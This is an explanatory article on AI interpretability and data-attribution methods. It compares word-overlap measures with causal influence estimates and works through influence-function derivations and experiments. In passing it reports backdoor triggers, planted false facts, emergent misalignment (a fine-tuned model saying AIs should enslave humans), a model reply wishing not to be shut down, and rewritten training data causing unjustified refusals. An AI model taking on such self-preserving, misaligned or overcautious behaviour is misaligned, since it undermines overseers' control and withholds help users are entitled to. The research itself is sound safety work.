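# Surface similarity and causal relevance in AI safety tools

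## How resemblance and causal effect are measured

Surface similarity is resemblance between two texts in wording, word order or format, regardless of meaning. Several kinds of AI safety tool rely on it. Some search a language model's training data for documents that share words with one of its answers. Others check whether a benchmark question also appears in the training data, compare a model's reply with the documents it was given, or name a component inside the model after the words that activate it. Users of these tools usually want to know about causes, such as which document produced the answer, whether earlier exposure raised the test score, or how the component affects the output. Shared words may be good or poor evidence of a causal link, and the way to find out is to change the suspected cause and see whether the outcome changes.

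### Some machine-learning terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them. During training, a program computes the loss on sample text, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Each training step uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers first train the model on a huge general corpus (pretraining), then on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning).

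As the model processes a text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations, for instance to test whether they encode that a film review is negative. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents the activations using a few features from a large set. Researchers then give each feature a short label, usually after reading the texts that activate it most.

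### Measures of wording

The strictest measure of resemblance is exact string match. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matches the answers of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, against all of the model's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens. The system sorts every suffix of the corpus in advance, so a search works like looking up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest runs of the answer that occur verbatim in the data, keeps those whose tokens are jointly the least common, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

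Changing one word splits a verbatim match in two. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the effect in code with renamed variables. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a method that compares sets of fingerprints, on a metric that rewards ranking the true source first. At 7 tokens, OLMoTrace scored higher because such short snippets rarely contain a renamed variable.

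A looser measure cuts each text into overlapping n-grams, sequences of n consecutive tokens, and counts how many the texts share. Short n-grams match many unrelated texts, while long ones miss lightly edited copies. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used 13-grams to look for two benchmarks, MNLI and ANLI, in OLMo's pretraining data. Both test natural language inference, which is judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The search found premises for 72% of the items in ANLI's first round and 21% of those in MNLI, but only 1–4% of the long hypotheses. ANLI's first-round premises come from Wikipedia, so the matches mostly show that the corpus contains the source passages, while the test items themselves are rare in it.

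Jaccard similarity turns overlap into a number between 0 and 1. If A and B are the sets of words (or n-grams) in two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Nobody can compute this for every pair among billions of documents, so large-scale tools estimate it with MinHash. A hash function gives each item a pseudo-random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each set. Any item in the union is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two minima agree when that item lies in both sets (barring accidental collisions). The probability of agreement is therefore J itself. With 128 hash functions the share of agreements estimates a true J of 0.8 to within a standard error of about 0.035, and each document shrinks to 128 numbers.

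BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula in search engines, also takes account of how rare a word is. For a query q and a document d, in one common form,

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)],

where the sum runs over the words t of the query, f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the document's length and L the average length. IDF(t) is large for words that few documents contain. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition can add, and b sets the penalty for long documents; Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, used 0.9 and 0.4. Word order plays no part.

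### Measures of meaning

An embedding model maps a text to a list of numbers, a vector, after training that pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. The usual comparison between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Embeddings can find a relevant document that shares few words with the query. On BEIR, a collection of search tests from many domains, the best embedding model in Velev's comparison scored 0.612 out of 1 and BM25 scored 0.427.

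The last option is to have a language model compare the two texts. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of OLMoTrace's documents on a scale from 0 to 3, and its ratings correlated at 0.73 with a human expert's. Both rated topical relevance, though, and neither could know which document had shaped the answer.

Comparing two other sentences with the reference sentence "The drug cures the disease" shows how much these measures can differ.

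| Measure | "The disease cures the drug" | "This medicine heals that illness" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest shared run | 2 words | none |
| Jaccard, single words | 1 | 0 |
| Jaccard, two-word sequences | 0.6 | 0 |
| Jaccard, three-word sequences | 0 | 0 |
| BM25, reference as query | same score as the reference itself | 0 |

Two of the measures give a perfect score to the sentence that reverses the claim, even though every measure gives the paraphrase zero. Using longer n-grams lowers the reversed sentence's score to zero, the same as the paraphrase's.

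Embedding models should do better here, and they mostly do. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 of them on triplets made up of a sentence, a true paraphrase, and an altered version with similar wording but a different meaning. The models scored the altered version at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was in 21% of cases where the alteration swapped roles (such as drug and disease), 29% where it added or removed a negation, and 31% where it substituted an antonym. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on several models and found that word overlap distorted the distances at every layer. Even models trained specifically for semantic similarity struggled when only a relation changed, such as who did what to whom, though they were nearly perfect when the altered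 sentence named a different entity.

Ordinary writing makes the problem worse, because reversing an instruction can take one word, while restating it faithfully may change nearly every word. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports that, in its test sets, natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original and full restatements about 0.06. Frias also audited a working filter meant to catch rewrites that change an instruction's meaning, which was set to flag any with a cosine below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.96, and the filter missed all 56 harmful changes in the test. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences had a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

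Embeddings still capture some meaning. Frias's sets are small (ten pairs per condition). When Frias held word overlap constant, the two best of nine embedding set-ups separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well, at 0.79 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Training on hard pairs also helps. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models of the time scored under 40% on them, and 85% after training on such pairs.

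### Causal relevance

A thing is causally relevant to an outcome if removing or changing it would change the outcome. For a training document z in a dataset D, and an outcome Y such as the probability that the model gives a certain answer, the effect is

effect(z) = Y(trained on D) − Y(trained on D without z).

Training involves chance, so a careful experimenter repeats both runs and compares averages. Other tools call for other interventions.

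| Tool | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data attribution | retrains without the document | the answer or behaviour in question |
| Contamination detection | trains on the suspect item | the benchmark score |
| Deduplication | removes the copy and retrains | memorisation, or loss on other text |
| Monitoring | gives a later system the text, or an altered version | what that system does |
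| Feature interpretation | switches the feature off or turns it up | the model's output |

Researchers often cannot run the full experiment, so they use a substitute. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) could not retrain an 8-billion-parameter model for every document of interest. Instead, they gave the finished model one extra training step on a single retrieved document and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. This is a real intervention, but adding a document at the end of training is not quite the same as never having included it.

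Interventions can also mislead, mainly when any one of several causes is enough to produce the effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites experiments in which switching off part of a network left its behaviour intact because another pathway compensated. The same is probably true of documents. If ten pages state a fact, deleting one may have no effect, but that would not show that none of the ten mattered.

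### Three kinds of error

A tool that uses resemblance as a stand-in for cause can go wrong in three ways. The first is *similar wording without effect*. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked whether models cope better with damaged test items (nouns removed, for example) when the premise had turned up in the pretraining data. In 80 comparisons only 7 differences were statistically distinguishable from zero, and those went in both directions. The match was genuine and made no visible difference to this outcome. (They compared items and did not retrain anything, so a small effect could have escaped them.)

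A training example can also affect a model's output without resembling it in wording. Chang and colleagues used their gradient-based method, a relative of influence functions, to rank training examples by their influence on a factual answer. Many of the top-ranked examples did not state the fact, but seemed to strengthen the model's priors about which names are common or what sort of answer fits the question. A keyword search is unlikely to rank such examples highly, and it won't reliably find a benchmark problem that someone has reworded.

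The remaining error, *similar meaning without effect*, is easy to overlook because it can occur even with a perfect measure of meaning. In the same study, BM25 was better than the gradient-based method at finding passages that state the fact in question, but the passages chosen by the gradient-based method raised the probability of the answer more. The passages that state the fact and those that raise the answer's probability overlapped more as models and training sets grew. Similarly, a probe can recover a concept from a model's activations, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that the model may not use that concept.

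### Why tools use resemblance anyway

Tools search for surface similarity mostly because it takes less computation than measuring causal effect. OLMoTrace handles an answer in about 4.5 seconds on one machine without graphics processors. In Velev's tests, BM25 took 28 milliseconds per query, against 154 for the embedding models built on generative language models. Pretraining a large model even once is expensive, and Liu and colleagues regard influence functions as intractable for trillions of tokens. They instead search for shared wording, on the working assumption that similar examples are likely to be influential, and warn users not to read the retrieved documents as causes.

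Outsiders studying a closed model often have to work from its replies, because without the training data or the parameters they cannot retrain the model or switch off its features. Replies can also be misleading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried a common test for contamination, which hides a word in a benchmark item and asks the model to supply it. In the sentence-pair tasks the model succeeded 43–70% of the time, but largely by copying the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, success fell to 23–35%.

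Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of ranking training examples, some using gradients or the model's internal states, others embeddings or shared words. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated, so they are not interchangeable. BM25, which scores shared words, often matched on instruction templates that recurred across the examples. The study involved no retraining, so it cannot show which ranking is right.

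### Shortcuts and saliency maps

Researchers have already found this problem in machine-learning models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under different conditions. One image classifier recognised cows by the grass around them. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, sometimes from a metal token visible on the scan, and did badly on scans from new hospitals.

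Word overlap is a shortcut of this kind. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models predict a premise implies any sentence built from its words. BERT, then a leading model, got 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the second does not follow from the first. Newer models still use shortcuts on familiar tests. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all nouns, the models that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, whose hypotheses contain telltale words. They kept 14–29% on ANLI, whose makers tried to avoid such words. One model that reasons before answering, Grok 4.7, kept about as much on both (43% and 38%), but it was tested on only 400 items per task. A safety tool that ranks by shared words relies on much the same shortcut by design.

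One test for such tools comes from work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image on which a classifier's decision supposedly depends. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones and drew the maps again. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed the same, so they could not have been explaining anything the network had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for probes and SAEs, which also give plausible findings on random networks. It recommends also running every such method on a randomised network to see how much of the finding remains.

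## Tracing an answer to training documents with influence functions

Influence functions use gradients to estimate how a model would behave if it were retrained without a given document. Statisticians developed them for small models. In 2020 Xiaochuang Han, Byron Wallace and Yulia Tsvetkov applied them to text classifiers to explain predictions and expose artefacts in the training data. By 2023 researchers at the AI company Anthropic had applied them to a language model with 52 billion parameters. Unlike a word search, an influence function is designed to estimate causal relevance directly, but its results can still depend a lot on shared words, partly because of the form of a language model's gradients.

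### The derivation

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise J, the average loss over N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new best parameters θ(ε) minimise

J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the loss on that example. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore

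dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the predicted movement in directions where the loss curves sharply and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat.

Let f be the behaviour of interest, such as the log probability of a certain answer. By the chain rule, the influence of z on f is

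I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A positive score means that extra weight on z is predicted to raise f. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −I(z)/N.

The formula can be checked on an ordinary average. For 100 numbers, the θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)² is their mean. Here H is 1 and ∇L is θ − z, so the influence of a number on θ is z − θ, its distance above the mean. By the formula, removing a number 10 above the mean should lower the mean by 10/100, or 0.1. The actual drop is 10/99, about 0.101.

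A neural network's loss isn't a perfect bowl like the one in this example, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so practitioners add a small constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion rows and a billion columns, so most studies of large models approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient is the product of two vectors: the activations that enter the layer and the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. EK-FAC assumes that these two vary independently, so two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs,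 can replace the layer's full matrix. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 16 million rows, while the small ones have 2,000 and 8,000. The small matrices give the main directions of curvature but can misestimate its strength along each one, so EK-FAC measures the strengths again from the actual gradients.

Even so, influence functions require a lot of computation. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) reports that scoring 100,000 documents for a single prompt took about an hour on 16 older graphics processors, using a model of about a billion parameters and cutting each document to 300 tokens. The paper estimates that scoring a billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take 20 days on 1,024 newer processors. That would cover at most 300 billion tokens,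 about a fifteenth of the corpus that OLMoTrace searches in seconds.

Some methods save compute by leaving out the Hessian and comparing the two gradients directly, using their inner product or cosine similarity. LESS, which appears in several of the experiments below, uses cosine similarity after rescaling the gradients the way the training algorithm does.

### Why shared words score high

When f is the log probability of an answer, its gradient is minus the gradient of the loss on that answer. This minus sign cancels the one in the influence formula, so the influence is the inner product of the answer's and document's loss gradients, weighted by H⁻¹. We can see how wording affects this product by looking at the output layer.

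The output layer multiplies the hidden state h (the last activations before the output) by a matrix W, which yields one number per token in the vocabulary, and converts these numbers into a predicted distribution p. Let y be a list with 1 at the token that actually came next and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is (p − y)hᵀ. Take one token from the answer and one from the training document, and mark the document's quantities with a prime. Ignoring the Hessian, the inner product of their gradients is

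score = [(p − y) · (p′ − y′)] × (h · h′).

The factor in square brackets compares the tokens that came next, and h · h′ compares the contexts. Suppose the model gave each target token a probability of 0.1. If the two targets are the same token, that token's entry contributes (0.1 − 1) × (0.1 − 1) = 0.81, and the rest of the vocabulary adds a little more. If the targets differ, and the model also gave each one a probability of 0.1 in the other context, their entries contribute (0.1 − 1) × 0.1 each, or −0.18 together. So when the contexts are similar, a document that continues with the same word gets a high positive score, while one that continues with a different word gets a mildly negative score, even if the word is a synonym.

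A training sentence about "the medicine" would thus score below zero at that position for an answer about "the drug". This is correct, because a training step on "medicine" makes that word more likely in similar contexts and, since probabilities sum to one, makes "drug" less likely. Shared words do have a causal effect on wording. The score misleads only if the user wanted to know where the model learned the claim, however it is worded.

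The score also depends on how surprising the shared word was. If the model gave the shared token a probability of 0.9, its entry contributes only 0.01. Rare shared words therefore count for much more than predictable ones, roughly as they do with BM25's IDF term. A document's score is the sum over every pairing of an answer token with a document token, so repeated words count each time.

Earlier layers behave differently, because the error p − y reaches them only after passing back through W. If W has similar rows for "drug" and "medicine", the two errors are similar when they reach these layers, and the synonym can score above zero. How much a method's scores depend on shared wording will therefore vary with the layers it includes. Luo and colleagues, for instance, used only the feed-forward layers inside the network.

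### Influence in larger models

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) summarises experiments by Roger Grosse and colleagues on four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, the query was a reply in which a model expressed a wish not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared strings of tokens with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest, they were about survival instinct and AIs with humanlike emotions. Similarly, when the query was a mathematical word problem, the top sequence for the smallest model shared only the word "clip" with it, while the top sequence for the largest explained the reasoning for a comparable problem.

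The researchers also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and scored the same ten English sequences again. The sequences influenced the translated queries considerably more in the larger models. Shared words can't explain much of this influence across languages. The top and bottom layers of the network responded to detailed wording, and the middle layers responded to theme. This fits the output-layer calculation, at least for the top layers.

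All of these influences were estimated without retraining the model. The estimates also suggest that a search for the one document behind an answer will usually fail. A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a reply, but any single sequence had very little.

### Fact tracing

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training passages that support a factual answer. In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues built a test set for it, FTRACE, and found that the word-matching method BM25 rivalled influence methods. In 2024, Chang and colleagues showed that the passages stating a fact are often not the ones that most raise the probability that the model states it.

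In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on three models. They first repeated FTRACE with 285 facts, ten supporting passages for each, and 5,000 unrelated passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, BM25's top 50 contained 87% of the supporting passages and LESS's contained 4%. They attributed this gap to the test itself, since the supporting passages share so many words with the query.

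They then built a test with less overlap. They chose 20 entities, such as Microsoft and Italy, and replaced each with a wrong one in half of its training examples. They call this semi-synthetic paraphrasing, although the rest of each sentence stays the same. One altered example states that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. A model fine-tuned on these examples may also answer that the Italian businessman Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The task is to find the altered examples that led to this answer. After training on the altered examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave the planted answer to 44% of held-out questions, compared with 2% without them.

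For both tests, Jiao and colleagues also removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest (ten per entity in the new test), retrained the model and asked the questions again. In the table, a lower figure after removal means the method found examples with more effect. "Hidden-state similarity" compares the model's internal activations on the two texts and uses no gradients.

| Method (Llama 3.1 8B) | FTRACE: supporting passages in top 50 | FTRACE: answers still correct after removal | New test: planted examples in top 50 | New test: planted answers left after removal |
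| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 87% | 39% | 31% | 27% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 37% | 40% | 63% | 20% |
| Gradients, cosine | 26% | not reported | 63% | 1% |
| Gradients, inner product | 1% | not reported | 23% | 33% |
| LESS | 4% | 29% | 49% | 23% |

LESS found almost none of the passages that state the facts, yet removing the passages it chose did more damage than removing BM25's. This was also true for the two smaller models. In the new test, hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine found equally many planted examples, but removing one method's choices left 20% of the planted answers, while removing the other's left 1%. How well a method finds the "right" documents is evidently a poor guide to how much the documents it chooses affect the model's answers.

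The experiment gives less support to gradient methods as a group than Jiao and colleagues suggest. On the 8B model, the gradient inner product did worse than BM25 after removal, and LESS did slightly worse than hidden-state similarity. Jiao and colleagues also report no run that removed random examples. The model had answered each test question the same way five times out of five, but some of those answers would probably change after any retraining, so only the differences between methods mean much.

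Swapping the names doesn't remove all lexical overlap either. "Canada" is the answer in both the question about Ferrero and the altered example about cheese. BM25 still tended to rank a planted example at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.83 (a score of 1 means the top result is always correct). A shared target token also raises gradient scores more than any other feature, so the word itself may explain part of their advantage in this test.

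### Harmful examples and refusals that resemble them

A developer who finds that fine-tuning has made a model unsafe may want to know which examples were responsible. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with up to 230 ordinary ones. They then checked whether the training example each method ranked highest for a harmful reply was itself harmful. For Llama 2 with the largest mixture, the best influence method ranked a harmful example first 7% of the time, compared with 98% for hidden-state similarity. For a reply about insider trading, the influence methods returned advice on recycling paper and an explanation of linear regression, while hidden-state similarity returned instructions for identity theft.

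Hidden-state similarity was also better at matching test items to training items of the same class. On sentences labelled by emotion, it scored 89% with Llama 2, while the best influence method scored 33%. On simple arithmetic problems, every method scored at least 94%. On backdoors (secret phrases that switch on harmful behaviour), the influence methods scored 72–82% with one phrase but only 16–43% with five, while hidden-state similarity stayed above 95%.

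Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions perform poorly on language models. But for most of their scores, they assumed that the harmful or same-class examples were the influential ones, which is close to assuming that similar examples are influential. They also ran one experiment in which they fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method had selected. For the emotion task and a grammar task, the examples selected by hidden-state similarity produced better models. This shows that the selected examples were useful for the task, but it doesn't show which examples had shaped a particular answer.

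One of their three explanations for the failures is mathematical. When the Hessian has significant curvature in only a few directions relative to the number of parameters, adding the damping constant λ makes multiplying by its inverse nearly the same as dividing by λ. The inverse Hessian, which takes the most compute, then has almost no effect, and the score reduces to comparing gradients. This would explain why methods with and without the Hessian gave similar results in their tests. They also found that the scores were unstable while fine-tuning was converging.

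Their remaining explanation, that parameter changes reveal little about behaviour, is weaker. They infer this because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance (0.13), yet the harmful data raised the success rate of attacks from almost zero to 91%. But the influence function multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the behaviour, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores.

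Hidden-state similarity may also have succeeded because the comparison was easy. The harmless examples in this study were ordinary requests, so anything about crime would stand out. In a harder test, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then added 66 to 121 examples in which the assistant refused a similar request. A good method should flag the unsafe replies but not the refusals, because developers add refusals to make a model safer. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is a perfect ranking. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content, is included for comparison.

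| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods, including hidden-state similarity, had been responding largely to the topic and style of the request. A refusal matches an unsafe reply on both, but should have the opposite effect on the model.

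For the version without refusals, Jiao and colleagues also retrained models after removing the 30 examples that each method ranked highest. On one set of toxic prompts, attacks on the 8B model succeeded 41% of the time before any removal, 27% after removing the examples ranked highest by WildGuard, and 23% after removing those ranked highest by LESS, which had the lower detection score. The results are noisy, though. On another set of prompts, removing the examples ranked highest by hidden-state similarity raised the success rate from 60% to 74%, even though nearly all of those examples were truly unsafe.

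### Do similarity and influence rankings agree?

Two studies from 2026 compared the rankings that different methods produce and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Anders and colleagues reported in June that BM25 and influence rankings agree significantly, while Schoenegger and Roth reported in November that agreement between different families of methods is low.

Anders and colleagues gave 100 short prompts, such as "To open the locked door, you'll need", to six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. For each answer, they ranked 100,000 web documents by BM25 and by influence, estimated with EK-FAC. With OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from none to almost complete, depending on the prompt. For the locked-door prompt, a page about Scrum, a way of managing software projects, ranked third by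 BM25 and 9,772nd by influence.

The agreement was also lopsided. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were among the 1,000 most influential, but only 28% of the 100 most influential were in BM25's top 1,000. Within the top 20,000, the figures were about 80% and 65%. On this basis, Anders and colleagues propose a compromise of collecting candidates with BM25 and then ranking them by influence. But in their data, a BM25 shortlist of 1,000 documents would have lost 72% of the 100 most influential documents before the ranking began.

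Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models on five datasets each and scored 1,000 random training examples with their 12 methods. They correlated the full rankings and also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods came from the same family. The only pairs from different families to exceed 0.65 combined a word-based method with an embedding-based one.

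Part of the difference comes from how strictly each study measures agreement. If two rankings of 100,000 documents share 11 of their top 100 and are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is about 0.0003. Anders and colleagues rejected rank correlation because it is dominated by the bottom ranks, which nobody looks at. But the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference, since Schoenegger and Roth also used one that gives more weight to the top of the list and still found little agreement.

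The material also differed. A random thousand fine-tuning examples may include nothing on the subject of the query, while 100,000 web pages probably include several documents that are both on topic and influential. Fine-tuning data also contains the recurring templates that distort BM25 rankings. Schoenegger and Roth also used BM25 indirectly, treating two texts as similar if they share words with the same other texts.

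The two studies also estimated influence differently. Schoenegger and Roth used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and a quick approximation of the inverse Hessian. Anders and colleagues scored the full model with EK-FAC. When they replaced EK-FAC with plain gradients, the overlap with BM25 fell from 11% to 1%, which they take as a sign that better influence estimates agree more with word matching. The result supports this if EK-FAC is more accurate than plain gradients for these models, but neither study retrained a model to check.

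### Tools that retrieve similar text

Some tools avoid the problem because they are presented only as ways to find resemblance. The OLMoTrace paper warns against treating the tool's matches as causes, and the tool ranks the documents it retrieves with BM25. A long verbatim match does show that the text was in the training data, which is often what a user checking for copied text or a repeated error needs to know.

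*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. The contributions from this layer add up exactly to the scores used to pick the next token, so turning a concept down directly affects the output. Madsen and colleagues also say that the model attributes its outputs to training data, but they describe that step as retrieving similar training data. A user is meant to diagnose a bad output by its concepts, look at the similar documents, and then correct the behaviour by adjusting a concept. Because the correction doesn't involve the documents, its success wouldn't be evidence that they caused the problem.

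### Reweighting and rewriting influential examples

An influence score predicts the effect of giving a training example slightly more or less weight. Luo and colleagues tested this with abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning data of four models by influence on 300 unanswerable questions and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. One top-ranked example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, paired with a refusal. They then retrained each model with the selected examples either deleted or counted twice, keeping the data in the same order.

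Neither change had a reliable effect. The results fluctuated during training, were sometimes the opposite of what was predicted, and showed no consistent advantage over changing random examples. Using other weights did not help.

The same examples had a large effect when Luo and colleagues kept the questions but rewrote the selected replies as abstentions. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after this change.

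| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked examples rewritten | Bottom-ranked examples rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Some of the gain came from unjustified refusals. For OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 71% with the top-ranked examples and to 68% with the bottom-ranked ones. Rewriting replies to encourage answering lowered abstention.

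A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, had similar results. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, OLMo2-7B scored 0.84 (higher is safer). Counting the examples that influence functions had identified as helpful twice should have raised the score, but lowered it to 0.82. Replacing the refusals in those examples with compliant replies lowered it to 0.42, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.63. On a set of jailbreak prompts, however, rewriting random examples reduced safety slightly more than rewriting the influence-selected ones.

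Influence scores didn't reliably identify examples whose removal would change the model's behavior, even though removal is what the formula models. They were more useful for choosing examples to rewrite. Removal probably failed because many other examples in a large fine-tuning set, and some of the pretraining data, also encourage a model to decline. In the experiment with planted facts, only a limited set of examples taught the false answer, so removing the right ones could nearly eliminate it. Rewriting an example avoids the problem of redundancy because it also teaches the model something new, so a large effect from rewriting doesn't show that the original example was important.

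Luo and colleagues compared influence with other ways of choosing which examples to rewrite, including other gradient methods and the model's loss on each example, and influence had the largest lasting effect. They did not test selection by shared words or text embeddings, so a keyword search for unanswerable questions might have worked as well. The closest method they tested was a probe that picks out questions the model represents internally as unanswerable. Rewriting the probe's examples worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones for teaching the model to answer, but much less well for teaching it to abstain, probably because many of the probe's examples already had replies that abstained.

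## Tracing misaligned behaviour to fine-tuning data with Concept Influence

An influence function needs a target behaviour, which in most of the experiments above was a particular answer. A single answer works less well as a target when a developer wants to explain a general change in a model's character, which may appear in many differently worded replies and may come from training data about something else. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as malice. They tested the method mainly on emergent misalignment, where the training data that causes the behaviour need not resemble it.

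### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with replies that all contained security flaws and didn't mention them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. Other researchers have produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips.

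Searching for shared words would help little here, because a database query with a security flaw has almost no vocabulary in common with a plan to enslave humanity. Checking the replies for harm wouldn't be enough either. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for a purpose such as teaching, training on the same replies did not make the model broadly misaligned. They suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content.

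Models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the question required the answer to be a Python string. This happened even in models that had seemed unaffected when asked the plain questions. Surface similarity between the training data and the question therefore had a causal effect on when the trait appeared, but it doesn't explain where the trait came from.

### From an answer to a concept vector

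When the target f is an answer's log probability, every word of the answer contributes to the gradient. Kowal and colleagues argue that this favours training examples with similar wording or syntax. They change only f in the formula.

Their new target uses a concept vector v, a direction in the activations of one layer. For the traits "evil" and "sycophancy" (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily), they used persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To make a persona vector, researchers prompt a model to display a trait, prompt it again to avoid the trait, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. If a(x) stands for the layer's activations on a text x, then

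f_v(x) = v · a(x)

measures how strongly the trait is active. The Concept Influence of a training example z is

I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive score predicts that extra weight on z would make the trait more active when the model processes x_test. (Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign, but without it a positive score would predict a weaker trait.)

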